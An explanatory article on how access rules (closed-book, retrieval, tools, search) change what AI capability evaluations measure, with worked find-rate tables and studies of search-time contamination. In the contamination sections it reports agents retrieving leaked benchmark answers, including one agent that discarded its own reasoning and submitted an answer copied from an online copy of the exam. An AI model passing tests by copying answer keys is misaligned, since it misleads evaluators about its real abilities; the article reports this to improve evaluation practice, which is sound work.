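# How tool and retrieval access rules change what AI capability evaluations measure

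## Access rules and the three kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as answer questions in virology, repair a program or break into a practice server. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, mark the results and report a score, usually the percentage of tasks it got right. The score depends on both the model and what it may use while it works. A language model on its own has only its parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. Evaluators can add documents, a search engine, a command line or an open internet connection, and any of these can change the score, sometimes by a factor of two. An evaluation's access rule states what a test-taker, model or human, may use.

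AI developers run these tests partly to promote their models and partly to find out whether the models are dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to testing them regularly against thresholds of catastrophic risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached only the lower threshold, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Anthropic also uses its risk assessments to meet its obligations under a California law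 on frontier AI and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Governments test models too. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests them on hacking and software repair.

Much of this work aims to show that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, or cannot do it well enough to matter. The access rule matters most for these rule-out claims, because a low score without tools is weak evidence about a model that users will connect to the internet on the day of release.

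### What a score measures

A test is valid to the extent that its scores reflect the ability it is named after. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model must repair real past bugs in open-source software, and people read the score as a measure of how well the model would repair bugs at work. CAISI pointed out in late 2025 that this reading is wrong if the model can look ahead in the project's history and see how somebody repaired the bug, because a programmer with a new bug has no existing repair to consult. The percentage would still be correct, but it would not measure how well the model repairs bugs without access to the fix.

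Validity also depends on the claim a score has to support. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The lower figure matters more to a hospital that wants to rely on a model. A model's best performance is usually more relevant to a rule-out claim, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success.

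Training contamination is an old threat to validity that arises before the test, when test questions or answers get into the model's training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual symptom as strong performance on the leaked test and worse performance on clean tests of the same kind. Developers often cannot rule contamination out. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems drawn from the abstracts of mathematics papers posted in June 2026. The model's training data also runs to June 2026, and Anthropic has not checked whether it includes some of those abstracts. Removing tools does not solve the problem, because memorized answers remain in the model's parameters.

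### Closed book, retrieval and tools

In a closed-book test, the model answers using only its parameters and the question. In a retrieval-augmented test, it also gets documents, which the evaluator either puts in the prompt (the open-book version) or lets the system find by search. In a tool-enabled test, the model can act as an agent, meaning that it works over many steps, in which it runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, and decides what to do next.

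The terms "closed-book" and "retrieval-augmented" come from 2020 research that aimed to improve question answering, not to measure dangerous capabilities. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compared existing question-answering systems, which could consult an outside collection of text, to students in an open-book exam. They trained Google's T5 models to answer questions without any accompanying text and called the task "closed-book question answering". On Natural Questions, a collection of real web queries, scores rose from 25.9% for a model with 220 million parameters to 32.6% for one with 11 billion. A few months later, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) connected a text generator with 400 million parameters to a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages.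 Their system scored 44.5% on the same questions, against 36.6% for the best closed-book T5. It also answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so some of the score came from memory even in a retrieval-augmented test.

Lewis and colleagues used the question "Who is the President of Peru?" In a closed-book test, a correct answer shows that the person's name was in the training data and that the officeholder has not changed since. It does not show reasoning, because the question requires none. If the evaluator puts a current news article in the prompt, a correct answer shows that the model either read the article correctly or already knew the answer, and the score cannot distinguish between the two. If the model has to search, it must also write a usable query and pick an up-to-date page. An agent with a browser could also open the government's own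 site, check the date and compare a second source. Its correct answer is good evidence that the model, software and web together can establish a current fact, but hardly any evidence about what the model's parameters contain.

Access rules affect the software task differently. Suppose that an open-source library prints very small decimal numbers wrongly. In a closed-book test, the model must write the repair from the bug report alone, without the code. Success would require detailed recall of the library, and quite possibly of the actual repair, so a good score should raise the suspicion of training contamination. If the evaluator supplies the source files, success shows that the model can read code and locate a fault in it, though an evaluator who supplies only the faulty file has already done much of the locating. With a command line, the agent can reproduce the bug, change the code, run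 the tests and revise. Success then shows something close to ordinary programming ability, provided that the agent did not download a newer version of the library and copy the repair.

More access therefore made the Peru question a worse test of the model's own knowledge but the software task a better test of software repair. Which of the three kinds of test is valid depends on the ability being measured, so they can't be ranked from crude to realistic.

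### The parts of an access rule

A label such as "with tools" or "open-book" leaves at least six things unspecified, and in some measured cases, varying them changed the score.

*NanoKnow* (2026) reports open-book tests of small language models with two kinds of passage: text from the models' own training data that contained the answer, and passages supplied with the test, which fit the questions closely. Every model did better with the supplied passages. The paper compares the training text to a textbook and the supplied passages to an answer booklet. Both tests are open-book, so a reader can't tell from that label alone which kind of passage the model was given.

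Results also depend on the date up to which the sources run. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and gave the same model, with unchanged parameters, a Wikipedia index from each date. The model named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the index matched the year in question, 12% when it used the 2018 index for the 2016 leaders, and 4% when it used the 2016 index for the 2018 leaders. Dates also affect closed-book tests, since the answer key has a date even when the question does not. Roberts and colleagues examined 150 answers that the automatic marking had counted as wrong and found that 17 belonged to questions nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article meant, such as which version of Microsoft Office 2010 is the latest.

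An evaluation report needs to list the tools a model had and describe the limits on each. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model could fetch web pages, but only from addresses that had already appeared in its search results or on pages it had opened, which is much more limited than free use of the web. Tools can also raise a score substantially without supplying any outside facts. On Chartography, a test of reading specialized charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with a cropping tool and a place to run code on the image. The older Claude Opus 5 went from 29.6% to 83.0%. The newer model's measured improvement over the older one was therefore 13 points without tools but only about three with them.

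The harness, the software that connects a model to its tasks, can also change the model's score substantially. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that the ARC Prize Foundation had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test the foundation operates. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with what the foundation calls a Provider Adapter.

The prompt and the files that come with it may reveal part of the solution. In CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, CAISI gives agents a copy of the target's source code. This is realistic for an attack on open-source software, but it gives agents more help than attackers on a closed product would usually have. Telling the model that a flaw exists is also a hint, because real attackers spend much of their time finding out whether there is one.

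The access rule should also include limits on time and computation, for the same reason. Anthropic describes earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, as very sensitive to time limits and computing resources, and the latest version has longer time limits. A bigger budget usually helps, but Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort on FrontierCode, where any change outside the scope of the task counts as a failure. At higher settings, its repairs were correct more often, but it also made small edits that nobody had requested.

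Any human comparison group also needs its own access rule. Lewis and colleagues defined knowledge-intensive tasks as those that people could not reasonably do without an outside source of knowledge. If the model may search and the people may not, the comparison partly measures the effect of having a search engine. Uplift studies, which measure how much better people do with an AI model than with the resources they would have anyway, let both groups use the internet to avoid this.

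### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

The clearest example of how much the access rule can matter is a test whose questions were meant to be impossible to answer with a quick internet search. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects, meant to be difficult even for specialists. According to the version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the questions were made this hard because models already scored above 90% on popular tests, which left little to measure.

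Han and colleagues recorded that in August 2025 the best listed scores without search or tools were 25.4% for xAI's Grok 4 and 25.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The best score with web search was 50.7%, but it came from a different system, Grok 4 Heavy, so some of the gap may be due to the system rather than to search. The gap also depends on the baseline. Google had reported 34.8% for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which was not yet open to outside testing, and against that score the gap shrinks from 25 points to 16.

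A cleaner comparison gives one model both versions of the test. A summary of Anthropic's results titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. That gain of about eight points is far smaller than the 2025 scores suggested. Yet Han and colleagues also ran Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research both ways, and its score roughly tripled with search on. These results need not conflict, because Sonar Deep Research is built around search and probably does badly without it, whereas Mythos Preview could already answer more than half of the questions unaided. *NanoKnow* found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale, with larger models showing smaller relative gains from a supplied passage. Because search doesn't add a fixed amount to scores on this exam, nobody can correct an offline score by adding a constant.

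The eight points reflect more than search. In the version with tools, Mythos Preview could also run code and had a budget of up to 3 million tokens (word fragments). For Fable 5.1, Anthropic capped both versions at 1 million tokens, but the version with tools still combined search with code execution. Because a search can return the test's own answers, Anthropic also blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model review the transcripts in both cases. The remaining gain may come from finding facts the model did not know, doing calculations it could not do reliably without tools, or confirming answers it already had. Two total scores are not enough to separate these effects.

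## Separating what a model knows from what it finds

An evaluator can find out which questions search helped with on a test like Humanity's Last Exam by giving a model the same questions with and without search and comparing the results question by question. This is useful because a model can still give answers it remembers without an internet connection, while the answers it finds depend on the search tool and on what is online that day.

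### The four-cell table

Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly in a closed-book test. With search it gets 330 more right, but it also gets 30 wrong that it had right before, so its new total is 700. Every question then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 370 (right in both) | 30 (lost) |
| **Wrong closed-book** | 330 (gained) | 270 (wrong in both) |

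B is the number of questions the model gets right both closed-book and with search, G the number it gets right only with search, L the number it gets right only closed-book, W the number it gets wrong both ways, and N the total. The closed-book score is (B + L)/N and the score with search is (B + G)/N. The net gain is the second score minus the first, (G − L)/N, which here is (330 − 30)/1,000, or 30 percentage points. The find rate is the share of questions missed closed-book that the model gets right with search, G/(G + W), which here is 330/600, or 55%.

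The find rate is better than the gain in score for comparing models that know different amounts. A model that scores 90% closed-book can gain at most 10 points from searching, but its find rate can still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Total scores give only a lower limit for the find rate. If a model's score rises from 400 to 700 with search, it must have answered at least 300 of the 600 questions it had missed without search. It could have answered all 600 if it also missed 300 that it had previously got right, so the find rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Mythos Preview missed 43.2% of questions without tools and gained 7.9 points with them, which implies a find rate of at least 18% for search and code together.

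In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 783 factual questions about events before its training cutoff, once with search off and once with up to two searches allowed. The model chose to search on 681 of them. Of those, it got 210 right both times, 295 right only with search, 33 right only without it, and 143 wrong both times. The net gain was 38 points, and the find rate was 67% (295 of the 438 questions it missed without search). But the model mostly searched when it did not know the answer. Without search, it answered 36% of those 681 questions correctly, compared with about four in five of the rest. The net gain over all 783 questions was smaller, at 33 points, so an evaluator should include the questions on which the model never searched.

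A find rate also depends on the search tool. On 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, Haiku scored 60.8% with its built-in search and 85.3% when Kale's program ran a Google search and put a summary of the top two results in the prompt. Annotators examined a sample of Haiku's failed searches on the older facts and blamed badly worded queries for 58% of them and poor sources for 28%. In the other 15% or so, Haiku had found the right information but not used it correctly.

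### Guessing and chance

Lucky guesses inflate the find rate. Suppose a multiple-choice test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and a model knows 200 of the answers and guesses the other 800. About 200 guesses will be right, for a closed-book score of about 400. If search then supplies half of the 800 missing facts and never misleads the model, and the model makes new guesses on the remaining 400 questions, its score will be about 200 + 400 + 100, or 700.

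The totals are the same as before, and the true find rate is still 50%, but the table shows an apparent find rate of 62.5%. Of the 600 questions the model missed closed-book, it finds the answers to 300 and guesses another 75 correctly. The table also shows 75 questions lost, all of which the model guessed correctly the first time and incorrectly the second.

Reluctance to guess also distorts the table. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) recorded how often 15 models declined to answer. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of closed-book questions and got only 16.0% right, which was about half of those it attempted. On a separate set of questions with search, it declined 22.5%. If a model behaved this way on a single set of questions, search would get credit for some answers the model could have given from memory. Requiring an answer in both conditions removes this problem but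 brings back lucky guesses, so it helps to report declined questions separately.

Most models' answers also vary from one run to the next. Suppose a model always gets 300 questions right, gets another 200 right half the time, and never gets the other 500. Two closed-book runs would each score about 400, but about 50 questions would be right only in the first run and another 50 only in the second. An evaluator who labeled the second run "with search" would report a find rate of 8%, even though the model couldn't search in either run. The same random variation could explain all 30 lost questions in the first example. Running the closed-book test twice shows how many questions change cells by chance.

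Chance moves questions in both directions, so it makes the net gain less precise but doesn't bias it. The standard error is √(G + L − (G − L)²/N)/N, or 1.6 points in the first example, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 33 points. With 100 questions in the same proportions, the interval would run from about 20 to 40.

Some evaluators give a model several tries and count a question as right if any try succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of answering each question correctly on a single try would score about 34% on the best of four. Subtracting a best-of-four closed-book score from a single-try score with search would therefore understate the gain from search, possibly by a lot.

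### Finding and checking

Even a perfectly measured table can't show how the model reached an answer. If the model was right both with and without search, it may have ignored the search results, used them to confirm what it remembered, or found the answer without drawing on memory. Questions it got right only with search are also ambiguous. Asked to identify a film, a model might remember three candidates and pick the wrong one. With search, it could look up all three and see which fits. The table would list that answer as found, though it came from the model's memory and the web only helped the model choose.

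Researchers have studied this problem on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025 to test web-browsing agents. The answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions, and the test's developers confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve them. In one published example, the task is to identify a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, once received help from ascetics, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. Each clue fits many characters, and the answer, Plastic Man, is the one that fits them all.

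Models now do very well on BrowseComp. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no closed-book scores for comparison. Search certainly contributes a great deal. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026), from a company that sells access to many developers' models, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 35.8% with one round of searching, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25, all on the same search engine. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Claude Opus 5 with one round (46.3%) but lower with 25 (82.4%), so which model looked better at searching depended on the search budget.

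OpenRouter considers BrowseComp hard to shortcut through memorization. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of that name, gives reasons to doubt this. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. These figures are generous because they count the best of four tries and the prompt told the models to make an educated guess when unsure. Still, a model is unlikely to guess the short free-form answers by luck alone. With tools, again on the best of four tries, MiniMax gained 28.5 points and DeepSeek gained 49.4. Their find rates were therefore at least 51% and 62%, so DeepSeek was apparently the better searcher even though it answered fewer questions without tools.

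The same researchers then looked for signs that agents were checking remembered answers. They used *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a version of the test with a fixed document collection, and removed every document that supported the right answer. The agents could still search, but only through irrelevant or misleading material. The average score across six models fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, so it abandoned or never reached most of the answers it could have given without a search tool.

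*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a failure of agents that use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But the instructions may explain part of the fall. The closed-book prompt asked for a best guess, while the standard prompt for the search agents told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that follows the second prompt should be less likely to give an answer it has found no support for.

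The researchers also traced where the key information in each search query came from. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved document. This is limited evidence that the models were checking answers they already knew, because someone who didn't know the answer would also think of possibilities and look them up. The agents used supporting evidence within three rounds of retrieving it less than a third of the time, which is a more direct sign of poor searching.

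### LiveBrowseComp

One way to separate finding from checking is to ask about things the model cannot remember. LiveBrowseComp, released in May 2026, has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was built. The developers took recent events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes, and discarded the famous ones because models might have learned about them in late rounds of training. Annotators then wrote BrowseComp-style questions about the rest. The answer to one question is the title of an eight-minute film from March 2026, and one of the clues is a production company named after a 1970s budgeting method.

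Each question went through three checks. Verifiers followed the chain of evidence and looked for other answers that might fit. Three more people tried to solve the question, and the developers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Finally, verifiers searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they could replace them all.

All 11 models scored below 2% closed-book. With search, their average scores over four tries ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract reports a drop from BrowseComp of 25 to 40 points, but its detailed results show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, with nine of the 11 models between 27 and 36.

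Rankings also changed, though less than the abstract suggests. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth and GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh, but the same three models ranked highest on both tests. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese-language counterpart. With only 11 models, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

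The find rate gives a rough indication of whether scores dropped because models could no longer use their memory or because the questions were harder. When closed-book accuracy is close to zero, the model would have missed nearly every question without search, so its score with search is almost the same as its find rate. If MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp from memory and found 28.0% of the rest with search, it would score 60.0%. It actually scored 60.4%, so lost recall can account for its whole drop.

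The same calculation fails for GLM 5.1. It answered 23.3% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book and scored 33.9% on LiveBrowseComp, which predicts 49.3% on BrowseComp, but it scored 68.0%. Recall leaves about 19 points unexplained, even though a best-of-four closed-book score probably exaggerates what a model can recall in one try. Some of this gap may come from partial knowledge, because a model that knows a period or an industry well can search it more efficiently even when it can't name the answer, and it would know less about events of the past 90 days. The rest could be due to harder questions in LiveBrowseComp.

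To check whether the LiveBrowseComp questions were harder than the BrowseComp ones, the developers had a separate group of people attempt both sets, using only web search and spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time, so LiveBrowseComp is unlikely to be much harder overall.

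The LiveBrowseComp questions may still be harder than BrowseComp's for AI agents alone. All the models used one search service, which may cover obscure new pages badly. The agents also had a fixed limit on how much text they could hold, without the summarizing that many commercial agents use to get around it. They probably reached that limit more often on LiveBrowseComp, where they took more search turns. LiveBrowseComp is good evidence that BrowseComp scores include a substantial amount of recall, but it does not give a reliable figure for how much. Eight of the 11 models still scored above the human rate on LiveBrowseComp.

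The test will also lose its advantage over time, because models trained after May 2026 may have seen the relevant pages. Evaluators therefore need to measure the closed-book score again for each new model and replace the questions once that score rises.

### Separate tests of recall and search

Another approach is to test each ability with different questions. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite has four parts. FACTS Parametric tests closed-book recall, and FACTS Search tests how well a model uses a search engine. The 2,104 Parametric questions ask for single facts that appear in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Most of the 1,884 Search questions require several facts in sequence. Every model uses the same search tool, so a company's own search product gives its model no advantage (*FACTS Benchmark Suite*, 2025).

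| Model | FACTS Parametric (closed-book) | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

These results, from Cheng and colleagues, show that recall and search are fairly separate abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second of 15 models in recall and thirteenth in search. The models also differed much more in recall than in search, with scores spanning about 60 points on Parametric and 24 on Search. Newer models have since raised the top scores on both slightly. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both, with 78.9% for Parametric and 85.6% for Search.

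Claude 4.5 Opus scored 43 points higher on Search than on Parametric, but that difference doesn't measure how much search helped, because the two scores come from different questions that the developers filtered in different ways. They kept a Parametric question only if five open-weight models had all failed it closed-book. For Search, they removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. A model that knows more than Gemini 2.5 Flash may still remember some of the remaining answers, so its Search score may partly reflect what it already knows. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not guarantee that every question needs a search, since models differ in their training data and cutoff dates.

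*REDSearcher* (2026) introduces a search agent and reports scores on the same questions with and without tools. It treats the gap between the two scores as better evidence of search ability than the score with tools. Its agent had the lowest score without tools of the systems compared, which makes a large gap easier to achieve. If a model forgot half of what it knew and then looked it all up, its gap would grow without any improvement in its searching. Its find rate would probably rise too, because many of the forgotten facts would be easy to find. Readers therefore need the score without tools to interpret either measure.

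### When search makes answers worse

Searching usually turns only a small number of correct answers into wrong ones. In Kale's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 243 questions that it had answered correctly without search, and it got 33 of them wrong after searching. The number can be much larger when the search results are bad.

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes 254 questions for which a web search gives conflicting or unhelpful results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4% on them without search and 11.0% with it. On questions whose answers dated from before 2024, search lowered its score from 35.6% to 14.8%, while on questions about 2025 search raised it from zero to 5.4%. Misleading pages seem to have replaced correct answers that the model had learned in training, and it had learned none for the 2025 questions.

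GPT-5 improved on the same questions, from 37.8% to 63.8%. It is a stronger model, but it also had a different access rule. Pham and colleagues put Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt, whereas GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search. They also tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions, so they cannot rule out that it found the dataset online.

Losses like these affect rule-out claims because an attacker can turn search off. In the 1,000-question example, the model answered 400 questions correctly without search and 700 with it, but it answered 730 correctly in at least one condition. An attacker who can test whether an answer works could get close to 730. Part of that increase would come from having two tries, so the comparison should also give the model two tries without search.

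Search can also worsen estimates. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) compared four models' numerical estimates with and without web search, on subjects such as salaries and health, using only 25 questions per dataset. Estimates with search were more accurate in only 39.8% of comparisons. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini Pro. Error fell only for GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, and that improvement was not statistically significant. All four models used low reasoning effort, so the results may not apply to models that think for longer about what they find.

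For some questions the right response is not to answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it made most models less likely to decline the unanswerable half. Much of the average drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which declined 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The rate for the other eight fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The unanswerable questions that models stopped declining count as lost in the four-cell table, and a test with only answerable questions would miss them.

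## When a search returns the test's own answers

When a model gets a question right only with search, it sometimes does so by finding material from the test rather than by finding the relevant facts and working out the answer. Search-time contamination occurs when a search during an evaluation returns material derived from the test itself, such as a copy of the question with its answer. A copied answer raises the net gain and the find rate just as much as a researched one.

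### How a search reaches the answer key

Researchers usually publish a benchmark's questions and answers so that others can run it, and copies then spread. The publishers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, limit access to their data on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. But anyone with access can upload an unrestricted copy. Publishers also add a canary string, a marker that helps AI developers keep the test out of their training data. Han and colleagues found copies with the marker removed.

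An agent working on a test question often puts the question's distinctive wording into a search query, which makes an online copy of the question a close match. The agent opens the page, sees the answer and submits it. In one log from Han and colleagues, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer to an exam question. It then compared this with the answer in an unrestricted copy of the exam and submitted the copied one.

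Training contamination can only happen if the test was available before the model's training ended, but search-time contamination can also happen afterward. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that a benchmark released after a model's training cutoff is still exposed, and that a private test set is compromised as soon as somebody puts it online. They treat search-time contamination as a property of a single run. The same model could research a question properly one week and copy the answer the next, because a search engine had indexed a new page in between. A benchmark's publisher therefore can't certify that other people's results are clean.

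Removing test questions from training data doesn't stop a model from finding the answers through search, and a model may still remember them when websites are blocked. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without web or file access.

### Perplexity's agents and Hugging Face

Han and colleagues made the first careful measurement in May and June 2025, when they ran three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They logged every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any source's web address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test.

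| Contaminated questions | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

This check misses copies on other sites or under other names, and its results depend heavily on the search tool. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

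Comparing accuracy on contaminated and clean questions may not isolate the effect of the leaks, because the two sets can differ in difficulty. The contaminated questions may have been easier, or they may have been harder if agents search longer when they are stuck and so find more copies of the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on clean ones, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions, which taken at face value would suggest that the leaks had no effect.

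Han and colleagues therefore reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked. Because the questions were the same, their difficulty could not explain a change in accuracy. Accuracy fell by about 15 points. The rerun also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that the simple comparison had hidden, probably because its contaminated questions there were harder than average.

The effect on a whole score is the share of contaminated questions multiplied by the drop in accuracy on them. On Humanity's Last Exam, that is 3.4% × 15 points, or about half a point, which for Sonar Pro is roughly 13 of the 2,500 questions. This estimate is rough because, with only 84 contaminated questions, a 15-point drop has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points or more. The effect on the total could easily be a quarter or three quarters of a point. On SimpleQA, the same drop would change the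 total by less than 0.2 points.

Half a point is also the effect of only one website. To get some idea of the effect of other sites, Han and colleagues ran the full tests under several access rules. Without search, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell sharply, while GPQA scores hardly changed under any of the rules. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on the first two tests only modestly. When the agents could search only Hugging Face, they scored well below their results with the wider web, so leaked datasets on that site can't be the main reason search helps.

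The last rule limited searches to pages from before each test's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were consistently lower than with unrestricted search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on the exam. This fits with further contamination from papers, blogs and other copies that appeared after release. But the drop can't be read as a measurement of contamination, because a date cutoff also removes new pages unrelated to the test, and Perplexity's filter relied on dates that some pages lack.

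### Deep research agents on medical tests

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face and asked what the agent had actually seen. They divide leaks into three types:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that points to the test or to a site likely to host it, such as an exam-preparation site. The agent may never open the page.
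- **Question-context leakage:** a page contains the question's wording or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** a page contains both the question and the correct answer.

They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source agent, on six sets of medical questions. They used address patterns to detect the first type, overlapping text to detect the second and a language model as judge to detect the third. On one of the test sets, the judge found 83.3% of the explicit leaks that human annotators had identified and produced no false positives.

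Explicit leaks were most common on MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, where the agent retrieved the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. The rate was about 8% on the medical part of MMLU, another old benchmark, and between 1% and 3% on the other four sets. Many of these questions came from real exams, so some of the pages may be older than the benchmark and be sources for it rather than copies of it, but the agent can copy the answer either way.

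Seeing the answer had a large effect. On MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it retrieved an explicit answer and 79% of the time one step later. These figures somewhat exaggerate the change, because steps with no working answer counted as wrong. The other two types of leak, a link to a dataset and the question without its answer, gave no consistent benefit. In both cases, the agent still had to solve the problem.

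Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. That figure seems to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on the 77 for which it met no suspicious address, a difference of four points. The comparison is again between different questions, and it rests on 16 correct answers out of those 77 and 21 out of the other 72, a gap that chance could easily produce. The agent retrieved an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions and got all three right. Even if it would have missed all three without the leak, its score would have fallen by only two points.

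The same method gives a nonsensical result on MedMCQA. The agent did better on questions without a suspicious address (90.2%) than on the whole set (87.3%), which would mean that contamination lowered its score. A better estimate starts from the 507 questions with explicitly leaked answers. The agent scored about 95% on these and about 85% on the rest. If both groups were equally hard, the leaks added 10 points on a quarter of the test, or about 2.5 points overall. If searching without the leaks would not have helped on the leaked questions, the agent might have scored about 72% on them, as it did on the whole set without search. In that case the leaks added about 5.5 points overall. Nobody reran these questions with the leaked pages blocked, so both figures are guesses.

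A high contamination rate doesn't always mean an inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so leaked answers had little room to raise its score.

Contamination also depends on which sources an agent searches. Valyu Deep Research had no leaks on the same 100 questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, the database of biomedical papers. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

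### BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a harder case because it tests search, so evaluators can't simply turn search off. Pang and colleagues examined five agents on it. They first flagged runs in which an agent searched for or opened benchmark-related pages, then used a language model to check whether the retrieved content matched the question. They also measured accuracy with leaked pages blocked and access to local files restricted.

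| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, before and after blocking | Whole score, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

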